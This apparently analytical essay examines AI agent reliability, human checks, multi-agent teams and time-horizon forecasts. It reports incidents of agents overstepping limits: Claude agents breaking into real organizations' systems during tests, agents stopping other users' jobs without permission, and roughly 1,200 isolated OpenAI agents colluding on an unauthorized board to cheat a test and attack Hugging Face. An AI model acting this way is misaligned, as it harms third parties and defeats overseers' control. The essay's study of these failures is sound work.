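The agents that researchers attacked in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) had very wide permissions. They could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instructions. The researchers built them with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants, and let outsiders message them, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

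In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option, and asked for confirmation. After the researcher approved twice, the agent carried out the reset and lost access to its mail, but it did not reliably confirm that the secret was gone.

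In this run, a person gave approval immediately before the damaging action, when a check ought to happen. But that was the person making the request, and the owner, who stood to lose the account, had no say. Counting approvals would have made the run look better supervised than it was.

The experiment also wasn't a clean test of agents working alone, because people started most of the actions and the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work by themselves. The researchers place the agents at level 2 on a different autonomy scale, which runs from 0 to 5, because the agents could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them and hand it over. An agent with nearly unlimited permissions can therefore still rank low on this scale.

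One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the researchers say they aimed to find such cases rather than estimate failure rates. To learn how many of the breaches came from a lack of supervision, they would have had to repeat the attacks on identical agents that needed their owner's approval for damaging actions. Some attacks would probably have failed, but others might still have worked if the owner had approved a request that looked harmless.

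### Tests that reached real systems

Companies often rely on a closed environment to limit damage instead of checking each action. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the environment was not closed. Anthropic's Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to break into fictional targets. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them, and they gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

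Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The incidents show that what an agent can change may differ from what its operators think it can change, so an estimate of possible damage based on a list of permissions depends on that list being correct.

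In one incident, a Claude agent accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to leave the test eight times, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. It couldn't leave, so it looked for other ways to continue and ended up attacking an outside machine. Somebody watching could have ended the run after the first attempt.

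Unlike most reported incidents, these can be compared with the number of runs examined. Anthropic first found three incidents in 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. It later found the fourth among runs with internet access that it had initially missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

Neither number gives a failure rate for ordinary use. In the tests, the models were instructed to break into computers and ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released versions. Dividing four by 481 million would be even more misleading, because the great majority of those transcripts came from runs not known to have had internet access.

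### Does risk rise with autonomy?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the more control a user gives up, the greater the risks to people. They collected descriptions of agents from surveys, product material and news reports, listed the values at stake, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how higher levels of their scale would affect each one. At a low level, an inaccurate model might pick the wrong tool. At a higher level, its errors feed into later steps, and at the top level nothing limits how far the outcome can differ from what people wanted.

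One harm can also lead to others. An attacker who hijacks an agent and steals private information can use that information to damage the owner's finances and find new victims. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a more autonomous agent can help with more things, but they conclude that agents under partial human control balance benefits and risks better, and that nobody should build fully autonomous ones.

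The argument is strongest for the worst possible outcome, because if a company only adds permissions, the agent can still do all the harm it could do before, and perhaps more. This doesn't show that failures become more frequent or that expected damage rises. Mitchell and colleagues present no measured failure rates, so their analysis can support the claim that autonomy adds risks, but not a claim about how fast those risks grow.

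Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures don't show that intervening less caused the improvement, because people intervene less when an agent is already doing well, and both the models and their users changed during those months.

The user's expertise also matters. In the sessions Anthropic studied, an instruction from an expert in the subject typically led to 12 actions, while one from a novice led to five. Verified success was about twice as common for users with at least intermediate knowledge as for novices. Longer stretches of unsupervised work can therefore coincide with higher success rates because knowledgeable people give better instructions.

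This can mislead badly. In an invented example, a company gives an agent 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and mostly leaves it alone on the easy ones.

| Tasks | Runs with checks | Failure rate with checks | Runs without checks | Failure rate without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 2% | 900 | 4% |
| Hard | 900 | 30% | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 27% | 1,000 | 9% |

Removing the checks makes failure more likely on both kinds of task. But unchecked runs fail a third as often as checked runs overall, because most of them are on easy tasks. A manager who saw only the overall rates in the bottom row might remove the remaining checks, which would raise the failure rate on the hard tasks from 30% to 50%.

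The opposite bias can make autonomy look more dangerous than it is. If people check complex tasks less because there are too many steps to approve, unchecked runs will include more of the tasks that were likely to fail anyway. A company could avoid both biases by randomly choosing which runs of the same task a person checks, while keeping the agent's permissions the same.

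## When the work is split among several agents

A company without enough people to check an agent's work can have a second agent check it, and it can also split the work itself among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a financial analysis in which one agent follows the news, another reads company filings, a third looks at operations, and a lead agent combines their findings. The first three can work at the same time, and each has less material to handle. But each sees only the parts of the others' work that they put in messages and shared files, whereas a single agent doing the whole job can see everything it has done so far.

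### Counting the links

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, just as n tools do. Ten agents have 45 pairs and 100 have 4,950. The number of pairs grows polynomially, and few teams use every pair. If all messages go through a lead agent, a team of ten needs only 9 links and a team of 100 needs 99.

The risk of failure depends on how many links between agents carry information that nobody checks. Suppose each link carries one message, each message has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and any uncaught error ruins the task.

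| Team | Links | Failure with no checks | Failure if checks catch 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, through a lead | 9 | 8.6% | 0.9% |
| 10 agents, all pairs | 45 | 36% | 4.4% |
| 100 agents, through a lead | 99 | 63% | 9.4% |
| 100 agents, all pairs | 4,950 | practically certain | 99.3% |

Ten agents that all talk to each other and check their messages fail about half as often as ten that communicate through a lead agent and don't check their messages. The table also overstates the risk of adding links between agents, because it ignores messages that correct a mistake.

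A single unchecked handoff between agents can mislead a whole team. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The agents that answered never saw the real question, so adding more of them would not have helped.

Coordination also costs money. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team took grew roughly as the 1.7th power of its size, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. They fitted that curve to averages from small teams with different structures, so it is unreliable for teams of 100. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. Both results describe cost, which can rise steeply even if the failure rate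 doesn't.

### Errors that agents share

Three agents voting on a yes-or-no question can be much more reliable than one if they don't tend to make the same errors. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 72.9% of the time and exactly two are right 24.3% of the time, so the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as a single agent.

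Errors can also cascade from one agent to the next. Suppose the other two agents see the first agent's answer before giving their own. If that answer is right, they do as well as before, but if it is wrong, each has a 50% chance of being wrong too. The vote is then right 91.6% of the time, which is hardly better than one agent alone. Cascades do more harm when there is no vote and each agent builds on the previous one's work.

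| How the three agents work | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| They vote, and their errors are independent | 97.2% |
| They vote, but the first answer can mislead the others | 91.6% |
| They vote, but always err together | 90% |
| Each needs a correct result from the one before | 72.9% |

Real teams probably fall between these cases. If half of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, such as a misleading document, that cause makes every agent wrong on 5% of questions. Three voters are then right 94.2% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 95%.

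Copies of the same model can fail together even when each makes a sensible choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a test with two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. Nine agents, each with one job, were told in identical prompts that the larger service had just completed a job. When all nine chose it, three jobs failed and the smaller service went unused. Had each agent independently chosen the larger service with 81% probability, the group would have completed 7.3 jobs on average.

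Discussion among agents can make their errors more alike. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which agents exchanged answers over several rounds. Many of the errors appeared only after the agents had seen each other's answers, and some teams suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. Because the study covers only failed runs, it cannot show how often discussion leads agents to succeed at a task they would otherwise have failed.

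### One agent against a team

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so it could not win just by using more computation. The changes in this table are relative. In finance, for example, the best team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, an increase of 81%.

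| Kind of task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all of these, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but that average is of little use for choosing between them. The finance task splits naturally into parts that agents can research separately. In the crafting game, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to the crafting. It spent much of its budget on unnecessary messages.

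In the study by Kim and colleagues, teams whose members never communicated failed 63% of their tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% failure rate of single agents. The researchers also report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for these teams, against 4.4 for teams with a lead. This figure is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, so it doesn't mean that the teams failed 17 times as often. It also didn't predict success by itself once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams. The teams without communication did badly partly because the software joined their members' answers together and nobody compared them.

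Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The software and crafting results fit this rule, but the best office team is an exception. The statistical evidence also weakens when the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark. The study used 2025 models and teams of at most nine agents, so the threshold may be different for today's agents.

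### When messages get lost or damaged

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, tested teams by deliberately losing, delaying or damaging a message. They carried out more than 29,000 runs, including undisturbed ones for comparison, with three arrangements of agents:

- Sequential: a planner instructs a worker, which sends its evidence to a verifier, which reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
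- Hierarchical: a supervisor assigns the work, receives the evidence and makes the decision.
- Flat: the sequential chain plus a direct link from the worker to the agent that decides.

When messages were faulty, the flat teams succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential teams in 3.3% and the hierarchical teams in 3.2%. Adding a link to the chain therefore prevented failures, even though the new link could also fail.

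The size of the gap mostly reflects where the researchers placed the faults. Five of the six main faults hit the message in which the worker hands over its evidence, and the extra link carries a second copy of that evidence. When that message was lost, flat teams' success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other teams. When a fault struck earlier, before the worker had evidence to send, the advantage was less than 0.7 points. The results therefore support sending important evidence by two routes, but they don't show that flat teams are generally sixteen times as reliable. On some tasks, a correct answer also counted as a failure if the expected evidence did not support it.

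The second route did little to reduce silent failures, which give no immediate warning. Among runs with complete records, overall failures fell from about 95% in sequential teams to 32% in flat ones, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%, so their share of all failures rose from less than a fifth to more than half. A lost message usually stops the work or triggers an error, but an incomplete one can look normal. In one run, the verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence.

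A second route also has to be independent of the first. In a follow-up test, flat teams survived every run in which faults affected only one route. When the same fault affected every route, all 18 runs failed, even with checks to detect bad evidence, because the teams had nowhere to get good evidence.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Even when every message between agents arrives intact, a team can produce a worse result than a single agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked single agents and teams of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers) to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how to balance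 safety against savings.

With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models and 1 to 5 points with the two least capable models. But in another task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. A developer therefore can't infer how a team will behave from testing one agent, or even from testing the same team on another task.

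These gaps measure a choice between conflicting goals, since treating fewer patients also saves money. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as the standard because they think it reflects how a fully informed decision-maker with the right values would weigh the goals. That standard is reasonable here because, according to the instructions, a missed case of sepsis is fatal.

They attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Each programmer had one part to write, and agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem once they had noticed it. Accounting for these three behaviors shrank the average gap across models from 24 points to 4. This does not prove that the behaviors caused the gap. A language model identified them from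 the records with access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels. In the news task, the same behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Tests of remedies provide better evidence, because the researchers changed the teams and ran them again. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 points. Having the manager also write a document on the safety of the whole system raised the gain to 32 points, enough to match single agents. Group chat and peer review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the news task, the lead and document together brought most models within a few points of a single agent, though Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

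### Agents that work for different people

Agents may also have to share something with agents that serve other users. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 such situations, involving computing budgets, clinic appointments, group bookings and software releases. They compared one coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. On average, the teams did worse in all four settings.

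In the computing test, researchers' agents had to share a budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose members could send messages, and 7% as a team whose members could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. The larger teams therefore had fewer active agents, about 1.6 compared with 2.6, even though the number of pairs that could interact rose from 6 to 120. The small and large teams faced different situations, so team size may not explain the whole drop.

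Some agents did too much instead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same situation. A group score can therefore hide a failure that matters a great deal to the user whose job was stopped.

Linked agents can also fail by acting before they read their messages. In the group bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it read the message before ordering in only 47–67% of runs. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%.

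Restricting ordering to a lead agent rescued only 47%, so the remedy that worked for the sepsis teams did almost nothing here. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients raised Opus 5's team from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A coordinator has the advantage of seeing every request, but teams can overcome this if someone identifies what is going wrong.

### Agents that were meant to be isolated

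In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents could hack computer systems. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent posted the first message on an unauthorized board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. Agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scoring worked. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

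A test of a single agent could not have revealed this, because even if the agent left a message, no other agent would answer it, improve on its ideas or join an attack. A diagram of the intended design would have shown no links between agents, but once the 1,200 agents shared a board, there were 719,400 possible pairs. Nearly all the activity came from one internal model, which may help explain why so many agents responded to the same messages in the same way.

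The incident does not show how quickly such failures grow with the number of agents. Nobody ran the same test with 12 or 120 agents, so the risk might rise steadily with each one added, or jump once a single agent opens a channel. The behavior spread from one message to hundreds of participants, but this happened over time in one group and does not show how likely the behavior is to start in a group of a given size. Investigators also examined this test because it had gone wrong, and it is unclear how many similar tests passed without trouble.

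Their data covered one week, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how well its safeguards worked. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized boards during training as early as May. To estimate a growth rate, researchers would have to repeat one test many times in a securely closed environment, changing only the number of agents and whether they could communicate.

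## Whether breadth and autonomy multiply, and what forecasts can assume

An experiment that varies only the number of agents, the breadth of a task or the amount of checking can show how failures grow with that factor, but it can't test the stronger claim that breadth and autonomy each increase the other's effect on failures. Testing that requires varying both and stating in advance what result to expect if neither changed the other's effect.

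### What "no interaction" predicts

Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of narrow tasks when a person checks its work. It succeeds at 80% of broad tasks with the same checks, and at 85% of narrow tasks without them. How often should it succeed at broad tasks without checks if breadth and autonomy don't interact? There are at least five reasonable answers:

| Assumption | Calculation | Expected success |
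|---|---|---|
| Extra failures add up | 5% + 15% + 10% = 30% failure | 70% |
| Success rates multiply | 0.80 × 0.85 / 0.95 | 72% |
| Odds of success multiply | 4 × 5.67 / 19 = 1.19 to 1 | 54% |
| Checks catch the same share of errors | 0.71 uncaught errors per run | 49% |
| Failure rates multiply | 5% × 4 × 3 = 60% failure | 40% |

If the agent succeeded at 60% of these tasks, a researcher who adds failure rates would conclude that breadth and autonomy make each other worse, while one who multiplies odds would conclude from the same runs that they partly cancel out. The claim that breadth and autonomy "multiply" is therefore meaningless unless researchers specify which quantity is multiplying.

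Success rates multiply when a run is a chain of parts that must all work. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey uses this picture to argue that one task with a low success rate is enough to limit an AI's autonomy. Statistical software usually uses odds for yes-or-no results, and so does the logistic curve that METR fits. A researcher who runs a standard analysis may therefore test the third row without having chosen it.

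The fourth row is the most useful for a company considering removing checks. If any uncaught error ruins a run and errors are independent, success rates on narrow tasks of 85% without checks and 95% with them imply averages of 0.16 and 0.05 uncaught errors per run, so the checks catch 68% of errors. On broad tasks, 0.22 errors per run get past the checks. If the checks also catch 68% of errors there, the agent makes an average of 0.71 errors per run and would succeed in 49% of runs without checks.

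Removing the checks then raises the failure rate by 10 percentage points on narrow tasks and 31 on broad ones. The agent is no more error-prone without the checks, but it was already making more errors on broad tasks, and the checks had been catching most of them.

For very reliable agents, the five rows give only two different answers. If the failure rates are 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.3% instead of 5%, 20% and 15%, the first two rows both predict a failure rate of 0.6%, and the other three predict 1.2%. Choosing a scale then only means deciding whether risks add or multiply, but measuring such low rates takes far more runs.

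Breadth and autonomy multiply much more readily in expected damage than in the failure rate, because expected damage is the failure rate times the average damage per failure. Suppose broad tasks fail four times as often as narrow ones, and wider permissions make each failure ten times as damaging. Together they multiply expected damage by 40, even if breadth affects only the failure rate and permissions affect only the damage per failure.

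### An experiment that would decide it

The published studies mostly examine breadth and autonomy separately. GuardianAgentBench varied the number of tools and turns, HORIZON varied the number of subtasks, and Dissanayake and colleagues studied how well people check code. None of them tested combinations of several levels of breadth and several levels of checking.

A suitable experiment could use jobs with eight parts each, so that broader jobs were not also longer. In the narrowest version, all eight parts would be the same kind of work, such as matching invoices to payments. Broader versions would mix three or eight kinds. Across the jobs at each level of breadth, every kind of work would appear equally often, so that broader jobs did not contain more of what the agent is bad at. Each version would run with no checks, with one check at the end, and with a check every ten steps. The agent's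 permissions would be the same in every run.

Researchers would randomly assign runs to conditions and publish all nine success rates, so that readers could apply any scale. They would score damage separately, in successful runs as well as failed ones, using a price list fixed beforehand.

The sample size needed depends on how small an interaction the experiment is meant to detect. With the success rates above, and if runs were independent, the experiment would need about 450 runs in each of the four corner conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point departure from the additive prediction. But runs of the same job are not independent, since agents tend to solve a job every time or never. If the true interaction varies between jobs with a standard deviation of 30 points, the experiment needs about 160 jobs, each run five times per condition.

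| Departure from 70% to detect | Jobs needed | Runs in the four corner conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 160 | 3,200 |
| 5 points | about 640 | 12,700 |
| 1.6 points (72% instead of 70%) | about 6,200 | 124,000 |

Repeating each job more often can't make up for having too few jobs. Even with unlimited runs of each job, detecting a 10-point interaction would take about 70 jobs. METR (2026) took several years to build its collection of 228 tasks, so the first row is realistic but the last is not.

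All nine conditions would take 7,200 runs, and people would have to check 4,800 of them. At 15 minutes per run, that is 1,200 hours, or more than seven months of one reviewer's time. A large AI company could easily afford this. Serious harm would still be hard to measure. If it occurred in one run in 1,000, the 800 runs in each condition would produce about one case. The researchers would do better to build opportunities for harm into the tasks, such as a payment whose confirmation gets lost.

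### The closest company data

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents, covering both task length and human help. An AI agent classified the outcomes of the researchers' tasks from January to July and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success generally rose over those months at several task lengths. People still had to steer the agents, especially on more complex tasks. Over the latest six months, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

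This fits the idea that longer work depends more on people, but it doesn't show that removing people would hurt long tasks more than short ones. The researchers chose when to step in, presumably when an agent was in trouble, and some of those runs might have recovered anyway. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which are probably more common among long tasks. And it grouped tasks by length, so a four-hour task could involve one kind of work or several.

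### What each growth law allows

Compounding errors within a run are compatible with time horizons that grow quickly from one agent to the next. Suppose every step carries the same risk, and developers halve that risk every four months:

| Month | Error rate per step | Length at 50% success | Success on a 500-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 138 steps | 8% |
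| 8 | 0.25% | 277 steps | 29% |
| 12 | 0.125% | 554 steps | 54% |
| 16 | 0.0625% | 1,109 steps | 73% |

Each agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, but the length that agents can manage doubles every four months. Length is a better quantity to extrapolate than the figures in the last column, which show almost no progress at first, then a jump, and then a slowdown, even though the underlying improvement was steady.

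By contrast, the same improvement could allow a large increase in breadth or a small one, depending on how risk grows with breadth. Suppose an agent can manage 10 tools at an acceptable level of risk, and developers then cut the risk 16-fold. If risk grows in proportion to the number of tools, the agent can now manage 160. If risk grows with the number of pairs of tools, it can manage about 38. If each added tool doubles the risk, it can manage only 14.

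If failures grew exponentially with breadth, even exponential progress would increase the number of tools an agent can handle only at a constant rate. METR's trend can't rule this out, because its time horizons measure the length of tasks, not their breadth.

### When high reliability arrives

A forecast that agents will soon handle day-long tasks usually means that they will succeed half the time. The wait for higher success rates depends on the shape of the survival curve. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart had the length of tasks doubling every four months. If that continues and the curve keeps its shape, these are the delays between the 50% horizon reaching some length and the horizons at higher success rates reaching it:

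| Success rate | Constant risk (k = 1) | k = 0.9 | k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 24 months | 27 months | 41 months |
| 99.9% | 38 months | 42 months | 63 months |

The columns for 0.9 and 0.6 use the ends of the range Hamilton found for the best models. The choice of curve makes little difference to the forecast at 80% but moves it by a year and a half at 99%.

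In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects that nobody has data at 95% or 99% success. This is a fair objection to forecasts of near-perfect reliability. Hamilton estimates that telling two curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent ones.

The table also assumes that developers improve reliability only by stretching the whole curve. If they removed the early failures on easy tasks, they could reach 99% reliability sooner without moving the 50% horizon much.

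### What a success costs

Many users don't need 99% reliability, because they can check the result and try again. They care about the cost of getting one good result. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours. For every hour the task would take a person, an attempt costs $10 in computing and $20 in a reviewer's time. A person doing the work costs $100 an hour.

| Task length | Agent, constant risk | Agent, k = 0.6 | Person |
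|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $212 | $237 | $500 |
| 10 hours | $600 | $600 | $1,000 |
| 20 hours | $2,400 | $1,716 | $2,000 |
| 40 hours | $19,200 | $5,899 | $4,000 |
| 80 hours | $614,400 | $26,819 | $8,000 |

The person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's cost rises faster because the agent also needs more attempts at longer tasks. The agent becomes more expensive than the person at about 17 hours under constant risk, and at about 25 hours if k is 0.6.

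Halving the price of computing cuts every figure for the agent by only a sixth, because reviewers account for most of the bill. Doubling the agent's horizon cuts the cost of a 40-hour task from $19,200 to $4,800 under constant risk, and from $5,899 to $3,431 if k is 0.6. Even with free computing, the reviewer alone would cost more than the person on tasks longer than 23 hours under constant risk, or 41 hours if k is 0.6.

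The column for 0.6 is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the task. In the earlier mixture of easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeded at a quarter of 16-hour tasks, which suggests four attempts per success, but it would need an average of two attempts for each easy task and about 65,000 for each hard one. A sensible company would give up after three or four failures and hand the task to a person, so its costs depend on how quickly it recognizes the tasks the agent can't do.

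### Benchmark horizons and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argued that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do on the job. He compared the forecasts with records from OpenAI and Google of how often agents completed the tasks of the companies' researchers. By his reading, agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

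METR's chart showed an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, Naam uses a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of a model's ability, doubles the 80% horizon. Estimates made this way are 33 times the figure for OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google, which implies horizons of about nine and six hours. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress, was off by more than a hundredfold. Naam also says the gap is widening.

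The success rates that OpenAI published in November support Naam's estimate of the size of the gap. In October, the rates were 46% on two- to four-hour tasks and 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through these rates, with three and six hours as the midpoints, gives an 80% horizon of about 10 minutes. Although this extrapolates to tasks far shorter than two hours, the result is close to Naam's 16 minutes, which includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

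The same curve has a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours. Press reports in November put the benchmark figure for models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. If that is also a 50% horizon, the gap is about 17-fold, roughly half the gap at 80%. A single ratio between benchmarks and real work is misleading because the ratio depends on the success rate.

Google's data are harder to use because, as Naam notes, its chart covers only one period and so can't show whether the gap is growing. Still, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is consistent with his general picture. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end and reports that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work.

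### Is the gap growing?

OpenAI's figures give much less support to the claim that real-world progress is slow. In March, its agents completed 23% of two- to four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. Fitting the same kind of curve to the March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 37 minutes, so the horizon almost quadrupled in seven months, doubling about every 3.7 months.

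That is as fast as the benchmark trend. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By Naam's rule of thumb, that rate also implies a doubling about every 3.7 months.

Naam's evidence for a widening gap is his finding that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. This could be true even though growth from March to October was fast. But four months is only enough time for about one doubling, and a change in the tasks that researchers give to agents could hide or create one.

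OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of the improvement since March, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). They could also have held the figures down. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, and tasks of the same estimated length may have become harder. To distinguish improvements in the agents from changes in their assignments, each new model would have to attempt the same set of real tasks.

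The best reply to Naam is that success without any help is a poor measure of an agent's usefulness. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon fails by this standard but may still save its user most of the afternoon. OpenAI claimed in September to have an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days. This meant work under human direction, so the claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on unaided tasks of four to eight hours.

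OpenAI's researchers value their agents. iXBT describes a survey of 101 researchers in which the median respondent would give up 40% of the team's staff for three months to keep the agents. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

METR's investigation of Anthropic also suggests that fast progress does not require agents that can work for days without help. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. Naam objects to METR's partial reliance on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and he cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending.

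### Context, grading or breadth

Missing context could explain much of the gap. METR bases the length of a task on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. A ten-minute job for an OpenAI researcher could be a 100-minute task by METR's measure, which would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. It is unclear whether this applies, because OpenAI's September post describes length only as the estimated time a human would take, without specifying which human.

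Grading probably matters too. *Against the METR graph*, an essay by Nathan Witkin, quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. According to the list, the original tasks were scored automatically and involved no other agents, resources were rarely scarce, and few tasks punished a single mistake. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark reveals almost nothing of substance goes too far, since performance on OpenAI's real tasks has improved at a similar pace.

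In November, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks requiring judgment to METR's tests, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers also complained of work that looked finished but contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

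Unclear instructions and broken tools also shorten an 80% horizon by a much larger proportion than a 50% horizon. An agent with a constant risk of failure and an eight-hour half-life would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours 35 minutes. If 15% of tasks failed whatever their length, because nobody could have done them as written, the 80% horizon would fall to 42 minutes. If 19% did, it would fall to less than nine minutes, although the 50% horizon would still be more than five and a half hours. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for such tasks and found that his overall conclusions hardly changed, but a small error in the adjustment could change the 80% horizon several-fold.

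The evidence for breadth is the weakest. OpenAI's agents succeeded far more often at some kinds of work than at others:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
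| Writing code for running models | 25% |

These differences matter for anyone using a single horizon for all research work, since the kinds of work near the bottom of the table pull down the average 80% horizon. But each row describes one kind of work, and the tasks in different rows may differ in length. The table shows that agents perform unevenly across kinds of work, but not that mixing monitoring with coding makes either harder.

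### From benchmark to forecast

Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours, she considered this much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The work week reported in November is at the top of her January range. Extending the trend in January would therefore have underestimated progress on the benchmark, although anyone using the benchmark to predict unaided work at OpenAI would have expected too much.

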